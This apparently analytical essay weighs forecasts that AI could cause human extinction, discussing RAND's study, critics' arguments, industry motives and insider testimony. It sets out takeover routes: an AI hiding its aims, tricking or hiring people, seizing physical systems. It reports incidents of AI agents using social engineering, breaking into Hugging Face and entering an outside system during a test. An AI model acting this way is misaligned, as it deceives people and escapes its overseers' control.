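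Gary Marcus (2026) published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* two days after Coxon announced his resignation, in reply to the television interviews that followed. Marcus doesn't believe machines are trying to take over the world, or will be soon, though he presumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually. But even if machines had the motive and the intelligence, and nobody could unplug them, he says forecasters would still have to explain how this leads to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He considers the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best so far, but finds it weak and unconvincing.

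Marcus thinks the forecasters know a lot about AI but little about the rest of the world. They are in effect predicting a war between humans and machines, yet he says they know nothing about how war works. He also accuses them of constantly underestimating humanity.

Real wars partly support this objection. Armies with far better weapons have repeatedly failed to subdue people who hid, adapted and attacked their supply lines. But those armies usually wanted to govern the population or had to answer to voters at home. An AI system that didn't care whether people lived would have neither reason for restraint. Human resilience also has limits. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, points out that some past cataclysms might have wiped us out if they had happened today.

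Marcus still takes the dangers of AI seriously. In his 2025 review of the book for the Times Literary Supplement, *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he summed up his advice as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." He placed the truth somewhere between the views of the physicist Max Tegmark, who called it the most important book of the decade, and the New York Times, which likened it to Scientology. He expects AI to cause deaths, according to Moriarty (2026), *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. In 2023 he described how this could happen if someone used AI to cause mayhem in the markets, Americans wrongly blamed Russia, and the dispute escalated to nuclear war. "Extinction? I don't know," he added, according to Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*.

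Some people who are much more worried share his complaint. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* criticizes the book for leaving out, among other things, an explanation of how AI could actually kill everyone. Coxon himself wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" and that he needs to work on it, according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*.

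### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In 2025 a group of sceptics tried to explain for themselves how AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, one of the group, is a physical scientist at RAND, an American research organisation that helped develop nuclear strategy during the Cold War. He describes the study in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether AI could kill us, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction unless everyone died.

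They examined three dangers that people commonly regard as threats to the whole species:

| Route | Main obstacle | RAND's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads can't reach everyone, and the nuclear winter would probably leave survivors | Cataclysmic, but probably not extinction |
| Engineered pandemic | Communities would isolate themselves, and AI would have to reach them anyway | Plausible |
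| Deliberate warming | Ordinary climate change would leave habitable places, so AI would need to arrange secret production of far stronger greenhouse gases on an industrial scale | Possible |

Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To prevent that, an attacker would have to kill about 99% of the survivors, who would be the hardest people to find. A forecast that nearly everyone dies therefore can't be treated as a forecast of extinction.

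The team concluded that to cause human extinction, AI would have to adopt it as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep itself running after society collapsed, because the initial disaster wouldn't reach everyone.

Vermeer calls each scenario immensely challenging and says none could happen by accident. But he also thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally, and he concludes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill us all. RAND's sceptics therefore failed to confirm their hypothesis. They gave no probability, so their study is compatible with a risk of 1%, and perhaps 10%. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits, and recommends fewer nuclear weapons, better pandemic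 surveillance and more research on AI safety.

Some of the findings also depend on present conditions. According to Gulf News, the RAND report says strict safeguards prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons "at present", but that this could change if governments use AI in launch decisions. People oversee and carry out the biological attack that the report describes. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) likewise presents the conclusion as a judgement about what AI is currently likely to do on its own. RAND's study of familiar dangers doesn't cover the new ones that Soares expects a superintelligence to invent.

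### Would AI have to want us dead?

Soares rejects the first item on RAND's list. He told CNN, in the story Scripps News carried, that AI could destroy humanity without malice. If escaped AI systems could better achieve their goals by running more computers, and had no reason to keep the planet habitable for us, they would "transform the world into a configuration that we cannot survive".

This makes RAND's argument about dispersal less reassuring. People on a remote island might escape a war or a plague, but they couldn't escape a change to the whole planet's atmosphere or temperature. But AI would need an enormous industrial base to change the planet that much. Soares's reply therefore removes the need for a murderous objective but increases the physical power required.

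Transformer criticizes the book for not explaining why people, who dominate the planet, keep monkeys around. Our record with other species supports both sides. We have driven many extinct, mostly without meaning to, and have spared others because some of us care about them or because we had no use for their land. But monkeys need roughly the same air, water and temperatures as we do, so a world that suits us mostly suits them. We would not have that advantage with AI, because computers and robots need neither oxygen nor food.

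A superintelligence would probably give up very little by leaving people a small habitable part of the Earth. AI would therefore drive us extinct through indifference only if it cared almost nothing about us. If it cared slightly, it might take control and still let us live. Collier's argument about learning from human writing gives some reason to think training might leave AI with at least a faint version of human values, which could make extinction much less likely without making a takeover much less likely.

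*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, argues that humanity will probably never regain control once it has lost it, so AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans. AI could also order some people to kill others. The Observatory cites historical genocides as evidence that a power in control can destroy a population with simple technology.

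This reply assumes that AI has already taken control, which is much of what RAND's team doubted. Unlimited time matters a great deal to forecasts of extinction with no deadline, but hardly at all to Hubinger's forecast for the next decade. If AI ruled the world and had a 0.1% chance of wiping people out each year, the risk would be about 63% over a thousand years but only 1% over ten.

### Laboratories, robots and human helpers

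Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, doubts that AI could easily turn a lethal idea into a lethal object. In the CNN story, he compares biological engineering to building with Lego bricks without the instructions, where one piece out of place can make the whole thing collapse. If biological engineering were easy, he says, designing drugs would be easy too. He also points out that information about chemical weapons has been public for years, yet attacks are rare, because laws, police and controls on supplies work well.

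The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the point more generally. In a passage Alexander quotes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Pinker says that any intelligent system is limited by what it can learn about the world through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that his argument needs nothing more philosophical than the fact that each generation of AI is more intelligent than the last and will at some point surpass us. That is a good answer to someone who denies that AI can become more intelligent than people, but it doesn't settle how quickly AI could learn things that nobody can work out by thought alone. A superintelligence might need far fewer experiments than we do, but an experiment that takes a month would still take it a month.

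Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, thinks AI could get round the physical obstacles by using people. He told CNN that plenty of scientists already ask chatbots which experiments to run, and that he can easily imagine a much smarter and more strategic system tricking one of them into helping it. AI with access to money could also hire people, who wouldn't need to know what their work was for. Khlaaf stresses that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had to enter on a physical drive. Such isolation can stop software acting alone, but it gives less protection if AI can trick or hire someone to bring the software in.

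There is already some evidence that AI agents manipulate people. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, mention an incident that summer in which Anthropic's agents used social engineering (tricking people into giving help or access). This makes Larsen's first step more believable. A single deception can go unnoticed, but a plan to kill everyone might need many helpers over a long time, and any of them could become suspicious. Xing's supply controls would also apply to a human helper. Larsen's reply weakens the claim that software can't act in the physical world, but most of Xing's doubts about whether such a project would work remain.

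Soares thinks AI might eventually need no human helpers. He suggests that it could run an automated laboratory, or that robots could build the factories and power plants needed to make more robots. AI could then survive without us, which would meet RAND's fourth requirement. Soares says people might pass the point of no return without noticing and try to switch the machines off too late. But AI's self-sufficiency looks like the most distant part of this scenario. Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling humanoid robots, and nobody has robots that reproduce themselves by the million. A forecast of extinction within ten years must assume either that AI speeds up robotics enormously or that it can kill everyone before it has its own industrial base.

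### Must a forecaster name the winning move?

Soares's main reply is that these details don't matter. A review in the newsletter Changing Lanes defends this reply with the familiar comparison to a chess champion such as Magnus Carlsen, whose victory a novice can predict without knowing which moves he will make.

The principle is sound, because anyone who could predict every move of a stronger player would be just as strong. If a superintelligence were to humanity as Carlsen is to a beginner, Marcus couldn't show that we would survive just by pointing out that nobody has described how we would lose. A list of known dangers, such as RAND's, can't rule out unknown ones either.

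But both sides in chess start with the same pieces. A grandmaster who began without a queen and both rooks could lose to a decent club player, and AI would begin without mines, factories or soldiers of its own. People might hand these over because they found AI useful, and many companies and governments are likely to do so to some extent. The comparison with Carlsen doesn't show that this would give AI enough power, so that claim needs a separate argument.

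Skill also counts for less when luck plays a larger part. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that nobody can accurately predict complex systems such as markets, societies and ecosystems, however much computing power they have, so a superintelligence trying to steer civilisation would face the same uncertainty as human planners. That seems too strong, since a good player can keep responding better than the opponent without foreseeing the whole game. Uncertainty matters more for an AI system that has to succeed at its first attempt. The best poker player in the world beats a novice over a long evening but often loses a single hand, and people might shut down an AI system after one failed takeover.

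Even if we were certain to lose to a superintelligence, we wouldn't necessarily go extinct. In chess, Magnus Carlsen can win while most of his opponent's pieces are still on the board. We should expect a superintelligence that is more capable than us to achieve its goals, but whether anyone survives depends on what those goals are and on what it does to the planet while pursuing them.

### Extinction, mass death or loss of control

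Forecasts can vary greatly depending on which outcome is being forecast. Suppose Carla and David both think there is a 12% chance that humanity will permanently lose control to AI. Carla thinks that everyone would die in a quarter of those cases, and that most people, but not all, would die in another quarter. David agrees with Soares that extinction is the usual result, and expects it in 90% of cases, with most people dying in another 5%.

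| Event | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 3% | 10.8% |
| Most people or all people die | 6% | 11.4% |
| Humanity permanently loses control | 12% | 12% |

Carla can reject a 10% chance of extinction and still accept a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, which includes any permanent loss of control. She and David agree on how likely AI is to overpower us and disagree only about what it would do afterwards. But a headline comparing her 3% with his 10.8% would make her sound like a sceptic.

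Someone who shared Carla's view of what follows an AI takeover would need to put the chance of a takeover within the decade at more than 40% to arrive at Hubinger's forecast that way.

For most people alive today, the difference between extinction and mass death hardly matters. On Carla's figures, an ordinary person's chance of being killed is at least 4.5%, well above her 3% for extinction. The difference matters much more for the distant future, because a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the Earth. But survival alone would not restore humanity's future if AI stayed in charge. If AI destroyed civilisation and then broke down because nobody was left to maintain it, the survivors might recover, in which case the disaster would not be existential.

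People could also lose control without any attack. A contributor quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, who has worked on what researchers call gradual disempowerment, thinks people could lose all power and go extinct, either quickly through a rogue AI or gradually, and considers this possibly more likely than not. The gradual route wouldn't require the secret plot that RAND describes, because people would hand over their power openly. They would also have longer to notice and change course.

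Talking Points Memo suggests thinking about smaller disasters, such as a rogue AI that seizes the electricity grid of the American Pacific Northwest and locks everyone out. People would probably get the grid back, so this would not be extinction or an existential catastrophe, but engineers can study how it might happen and prepare for it.

The critics' arguments lower different parts of these estimates. RAND's point that some people would survive almost any disaster is a reason to lower the estimated chance of extinction, but little reason to think the survivors would be in charge. Xing's obstacles and Marcus's complaint about war matter more, because AI can't take control if it can't obtain what it needs or defeat people who fight back. Someone persuaded by Xing and Marcus should lower all three of Carla's figures, while someone persuaded only by RAND should lower the first and leave the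 12% unchanged.

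## Do the warnings serve the companies or distract from present harms?

Many critics ask who benefits when people in the AI industry talk about extinction, rather than arguing about wars, laboratories or survivors. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour charges that insiders who warn of extinction are advertising the importance of their own work, and that the warnings distract from damage AI is already doing. These charges need different evidence, because a sincere warning could still draw attention away from surveillance, and a cynical one might distract nobody.

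### The sales pitch

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to (*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, 2026). A company that wants a trillion-dollar valuation has to convince investors that its technology is extraordinarily powerful, and a warning that it could end civilisation makes it sound that way. Serazio jokes that if AI can do that, it can surely handle some of your emails. He accepts that the danger could be real as well.

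In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) believes that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith, though he too suspects that alarm can work as salesmanship. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball blames the companies for spreading a myth of brilliant men whose creations the rest of us can't understand. He thinks they have done it so well that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". This criticism is harder to answer than an accusation of lying, because proving that an insider is sincere doesn't refute it.

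Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher, is quoted in Gulf News as saying doomsday scenarios appeal to AI labs because they help to "recruit certain types of folks". If he is right, the companies have hired many people who already found the scenarios convincing, so agreement among their staff is weaker evidence for the scenarios than it looks.

Marcus is more concerned with the results of the warnings than with the motives behind them. He thinks a decade of doom talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever people warn that AI will kill everyone. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he calls the talk "essentially free publicity" and argues that it helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He doesn't accuse Coxon of lying, and in his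 September reply to the television interviews he defended Coxon against false claims about his career and accepted that at least some companies believe what they say.

Investment grew after the warnings, but that is weak evidence that the warnings attracted it. Serazio notes that the open letter of March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, but the letter also came only months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 1,300% to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Growth like that would interest investors even without any warnings of extinction. Marcus could still be right about the earlier years, when the companies had few sales, but he offers no way to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the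 products.

Critics also disagree about what the companies want from governments. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes a 2023 Nature editorial claiming that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Others suspect the companies of wanting strict rules that would shut out smaller rivals. That is possible too, since a ban on releasing AI models publicly would protect companies that keep theirs private. But anyone who treats both strict and weak rules as proof of the same motive isn't testing whether the companies have that motive.

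### What the warnings cost

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and staff have to stay for six before they own any of their shares, as Axios' *Scoop* reported. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owns equity in OpenAI, so he gains if his warnings make AI companies more valuable and loses if they lead to a pause.

Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote, but it isn't evidence that Hubinger and Marks, who still work at Anthropic, were sincere. Still, Hubinger's statement would be a strange way to promote the company. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely, and they have presented their company as the careful one ever since. It would help such a company to claim that AI is dangerous and that it knows how to handle the danger, but Hubinger said that Anthropic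 has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express them more freely in private. People using the warnings as advertising would do the opposite, though readers have only his word for what he heard.

Kantrowitz wrote in Big Technology in September that if the warnings were marketing, they were "a massive failure". He pointed out that politicians were already using them to call for hearings and pauses. The companies needed to grow quickly to justify their valuations, and he thought the controversy could hurt their plans to go public.

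Anthropic's share sale on 19 November, ten weeks after Coxon's posts, is a partial test of whether the warnings serve the companies. Anthropic had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share but got $83, and the price rose another 17% on the first day. Investors asked for about six times as many shares as were on offer, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic makes a $1.8 trillion debut*. The company raised more than $107 billion, including a private sale to other companies. Its seven founders sold shares worth about $1.9 billion, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts their combined stakes at nearly $150 billion.

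The row didn't ruin the sale, but this doesn't show that it helped. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, when the warnings were still fresh. They cut this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on Anthropic's finances, and to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. They seem to have been reacting to the accounts and the market, and nobody knows what the shares would have fetched if Coxon had kept quiet.

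The warnings could still cost the companies money. Anthropic has committed nearly $900 billion to computing infrastructure, so it would suffer badly if governments restricted new data centres. Local opposition to data centres is growing, but people have other reasons to dislike them, and it is hard to say how much of the opposition comes from fear of extinction.

### Who else has something to gain

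Kantrowitz thinks speaking out is poor marketing for the companies but benefits the whistleblowers, who can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that lobby against AI. He adds that this doesn't invalidate what they say. Marcus estimates that the people he calls doomers have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more, so organisations that study the danger have a financial interest in people fearing it.

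Sceptics also have interests. Marcus founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company later bought by Uber, as Improve the News notes. LeCun is building an alternative to language models and stands to gain if investors decide they are a dead end. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote an essay against making extinction a priority, is a vice president at Google. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, suggests in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that the warnings might be marketing for some people, "at least in part". She recently published a book about prediction and power, and an argument about doomsday forecasts is good publicity for it.

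A person's interests don't always clearly favour one side. Guerrero-Saade works for SentinelOne, a cybersecurity firm that might do more business if customers were frightened of AI, so his scepticism may go against his employer's interest. He also sits on the Frontier Risk Council of OpenAI, one of the companies he criticises.

A disclosed interest is often less informative than the argument itself. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) advised policymakers to concentrate on more urgent harms, and disclosed that Meta donates to Brookings. It also claimed that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. That claim now looks wrong given METR's findings at Anthropic, and a reader can discover this without knowing about Meta's donations.

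### How much should a motive count?

A warning that helps to sell AI can still be true. Flood insurers profit from the fear of floods, but you find out whether a house will flood by looking at the river. Price thinks decision-makers should ignore attacks on the motives of people who warn of danger, unless the attacks bear on the credibility of the advice. A financial motive does bear on credibility, because it gives someone a reason to warn whether or not the danger is real.

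A warning is weaker evidence of danger if some researchers would give it regardless. Suppose researchers at AI companies warn 60% of the time if the danger is serious and 10% of the time if it isn't. A warning is then six times as likely if the danger is serious, so a reader who thought there was a 10% chance of serious danger should raise that to 40% after hearing one. Now suppose half of the researchers would warn in either case because they benefit from it, while the rest behave as before. Warnings then come 80% of the time if the danger is serious and 55% of the time if it isn't. A warning is now only about 1.5 times as likely if the danger is serious, and the reader should go only from 10% to about 14%.

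If every researcher would warn whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the warnings would be worthless as evidence. Someone who dismisses every insider as a salesman should go back to the estimate they had before hearing the warnings, but that suspicion alone gives them no reason to go lower. They still have to judge AI's capability, its aims and its power.

Reassurance should be judged the same way. If an executive would call AI safe whatever the evidence, hearing it from that executive shouldn't change anyone's mind. Coxon's warning should be discounted less than most because he lost something by giving it. But sincere people are often wrong, and how much weight his belief deserves depends on what he was in a position to know.

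### Do the warnings crowd out present harms?

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes the distraction charge in detail. It points out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time and funders have to choose. If extinction becomes a global priority, the writers expect less effort to go into mass surveillance, biased decisions by AI systems and the effects of AI on workers. They compare extinction from AI with an asteroid strike, which could also wipe us out but is so unlikely that societies spend little on it. They object to ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as the 2023 statement did, but they don't want research on it to stop.

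Their argument works only if extinction from AI is very unlikely, as they say it is, so it can't be a reason to reject a high forecast. Someone who believed Hubinger's forecast could use the same reasoning to conclude that work on biased algorithms distracts from preventing extinction.

Ball worries that doom talk also shifts blame from companies to their AI. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, many reports said the AI had "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards, had accidentally left a route to the internet and could have stopped the agents at any time if staff had been paying attention. The complaint about the coverage is fair, but it isn't a reason to worry less about misalignment, since careless companies make misbehaving AI more dangerous.

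Two political scientists in Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi, tested whether warnings of existential risk from AI make the public care less about its present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, a service that finds people for research studies, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

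One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

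The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed relative to those of people who read nothing.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | February | May | June |
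|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likely within ten years | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some effects will appear by chance. After they corrected for this, only February's increase was statistically significant. May's drop of 0.42, the only result that supports the distraction charge, narrowly missed significance and didn't recur in the larger June experiment. In June, participants also rated the immediate harms as more likely than the existential ones.

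The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people less worried about deepfakes or job losses. But reading five headlines is different from watching weeks of television interviews, and participants can rate every danger highly without having to choose between them. Legislators who spend a month on hearings about superintelligence can't spend that month on facial recognition, and a foundation can't give away the same money twice. Richards and colleagues worry about such limits on time and money, which a survey experiment doesn't reproduce. Hoes makes a suitably modest claim in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" take attention away from present ones.

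There is less evidence about governments. The Brookings article reports that the international AI conferences of 2023 and 2024 focused on safety, but policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025. So governments' attention to extinction can decline, although that doesn't show that surveillance or discrimination got the attention instead.

Campaigners have their own reason to talk about nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications organisations, argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. They published this ten months before Coxon's posts, which may have changed how the public responds. If they are right, extinction is a poor subject for a campaign, but warnings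 about it are also unlikely to have drawn many people away from other causes.

Price asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, since any sensible regulation of AI has to deal with both. Some measures help with both. Richards and colleagues favour research on detecting manipulative behaviour by AI, which would be useful against today's scams and against a system trying to escape human control. Other measures require a choice between the two. Limits on the open release of AI models might keep a dangerous system out of the wrong hands, but Richards and colleagues warn that they could make it harder to promote transparency and prevent monopolies.

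## What do insiders know that outsiders do not?

On 13 September, five days after he announced his resignation, Coxon told the BBC that people still working in AI were "genuinely frightened". He also said there was "a strong chance" that AI would end humanity in the near term if its development didn't slow soon, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). Coxon had worked with these people and could describe their fear first-hand, but he had no first-hand knowledge of whether AI would end humanity.

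Warnings from insiders often combine five claims:

- Colleagues believe AI could kill everyone.
- Unreleased models do alarming things.
- Safety research is not keeping up.
- Companies take risks because they are afraid of falling behind.
- Humanity may die out.

People who work at an AI company can have direct evidence about their colleagues, models, safety research and management. But whether humanity dies out also depends on biology, war, politics and economics, and people learn little about those subjects from training language models.

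### What access reveals

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks agree that fear is common among their colleagues. Marks wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down", according to The Washington Times (2026). But none of them gave a count. Coxon had spent four months at Anthropic when speaking of "the people building AI", who number in the thousands. Most employees hear mainly from their own team and friends. A confidential poll would be an easy way to measure how common the fear is. Anthropic already asks its staff how much AI helps them, so it could also ask how likely they think extinction is.

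Marks says that senior staff worry more. They may have become more afraid as they learned more, or they may have been more worried from the start. Anthropic's most senior people include its founders, who left OpenAI over safety. They would probably worry more than recent recruits even if they had learned nothing in their senior roles.

Insiders are better placed than outsiders to report what the newest models can do. In July, employees of several AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and some added comments, which akrolsmir copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Nicholas Joseph, who leads pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. His colleague Alex Cloud wrote his own code a year earlier and now only gives Claude instructions. METR's later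 finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up fits these accounts.

Yet insiders can have the transcripts and still miss or misread what is in them. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that a Claude model got into a real outside system during a security test in January 2026, and that Anthropic noticed only in August, while it was gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. It also corrected its account of three similar break-ins. It had said the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of a simulation, but in September it conceded that it should not have made such a strong claim about what Claude believed.

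On safety research, Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is very strong testimony, because he leads the work and would know of a plan if there were one. Outsiders had already reached a similar view. Gonzales notes that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety in an index based on evidence available by 3 June. Hubinger's admission ruled out the possibility that Anthropic had a solution it hadn't published.

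Coxon's evidence about how companies make decisions is thinner. He wrote that OpenAI "has not internalised the civilisational stakes", whereas Anthropic understands them but believes it must win the race because nobody else will act responsibly (LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026)). In his resignation thread he said neither company was acting responsibly, but he then told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two and wasn't currently cutting corners on safety. These statements are consistent if he thinks the race itself is irresponsible, however careful a company is. In that case, his complaint is mostly about the competition between the companies, which is public knowledge, rather than secret misconduct.

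Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objects that the former Anthropic researcher produced no emails or screenshots and no specific case in which leaders ignored a warning sign. The researcher also named no project that somebody could shut down. The lack of documents is a serious gap because only insiders can provide them. Confidentiality rules may have prevented him from sharing any. He may also have had little to share. Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, describes him as a rank-and-file employee, and such employees seldom attend the meetings where executives decide how much risk to accept.

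Other employees do support what he says about the pressure. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote beside his signature in July that the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team there, wrote that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks. Swante Scholz of Google worries that his company is contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. The pressure is easy to believe in because people at rival companies all describe it, but none of these comments includes the example Forlini wanted.

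### Where the expertise runs out

Marcus accepts Coxon's account of the laboratories but doubts that people who forecast extinction know much about war or the other fields involved. Coxon's three years of pre-training research qualify him to talk about how fast models improve, but not about whether an engineered virus would reach every inhabited island.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 40% chance that AI becomes far more capable than people within ten years, and a 30% chance that its aims would then differ from ours. The chance of both is 12%. Someone with inside knowledge might raise the two figures to 80% and 50%, which makes the chance of both 40%. Extinction also depends on whether such an AI could overpower us and whether everyone would then die. If the combined chance of those two steps is 10%, the insider's estimate of extinction is 4%. If it is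 90%, the estimate is 36%. The inside knowledge more than triples the estimated risk in both cases, but insiders can't use it to determine whether 10% or 90% is closer to the truth.

Access does help a little with the later steps. Companies can measure how well their models hack and persuade, which bears on whether AI could overpower people, and they see how customers try to misuse those models. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios that researchers say could put humanity at risk* reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with research on making chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes carry, progressively more harmful. Only Anthropic could have told us about that request, but it is evidence only that somebody asked. Virologists and epidemiologists would have to judge whether the research would have worked and whether any such disease could kill everyone.

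Ball makes a stronger claim than Marcus. He thinks working in the industry makes people less reliable as commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to the OpenAI agents' hacking. Ball complains that anyone could have improvised that answer without inside knowledge. He also says that Hinton, a Nobel laureate, dismays cognitive scientists with his claims about AI and consciousness, and that Demis Hassabis, another laureate and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, bewildered drug developers by forecasting that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

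These are good examples of experts straying outside their field, and Ball is right that Coxon's CNN answer should not change the mind of anyone who had already read about the hacking. But to show that the industry makes people less reliable, Ball would have to compare insiders' predictions with outsiders' on the same questions. On the speed of AI progress, outsiders have hardly done better. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating that speed. Ball's claim also can't be true of all five parts of a warning, since no outsider could have said with Hubinger's authority that Anthropic lacks a plan.

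### Insiders who are not worried

Insiders also include some of the best-known sceptics, such as LeCun, who spent years at Meta. Sara Hooker, who used to work at Google and co-founded the AI company Adaption, says extinction "isn't a credible risk" (NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*). She recalls that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, once considered GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and says the model now seems quaint. So insiders can raise false alarms, but that one was about a particular model, and Coxon and Hubinger both say today's models are not the danger.

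After Coxon's posts, several people who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind told the BBC they doubted that AI would cause mass death. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë...*, an Albanian report of the BBC article, says some answered with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". They complained that claims of extinction often rest on highly hypothetical scenarios without concrete evidence. A former OpenAI employee who knew Coxon there thought his fears exaggerated for the same reason. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

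These replies weaken the claim that "the people building AI" share Coxon's fear more than they weaken the case for the fear itself. Fraser's objection works against Yudkowsky and Soares, who think disaster is nearly certain, but Hubinger never said anything was inevitable. The sceptics also have the same limits as the people they criticise. For example, a data scientist at Meta is no better placed than a pre-training researcher at Anthropic to judge whether humanity would survive a pandemic.

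Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding an AI safety company this year, gave the BBC a different explanation for the mockery. He said people in the industry have discussed the idea for years, and employees didn't start believing last week that AI would kill everyone. If so, many of them formed their views long before they saw the current models, and those views can't be based on secret evidence from inside. Carlsmith, for example, already put the risk of disempowerment above 10% in May 2022, before he worked for an AI developer. His estimate may be sound, but his current job at Anthropic doesn't make it more credible.

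A change of mind after years of access is more informative. Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and added "I'm honestly not sure" (quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026)). His statement is much milder than Hubinger's, but it suggests that he had recently seen something that surprised him.

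### Who joins, who leaves and who speaks

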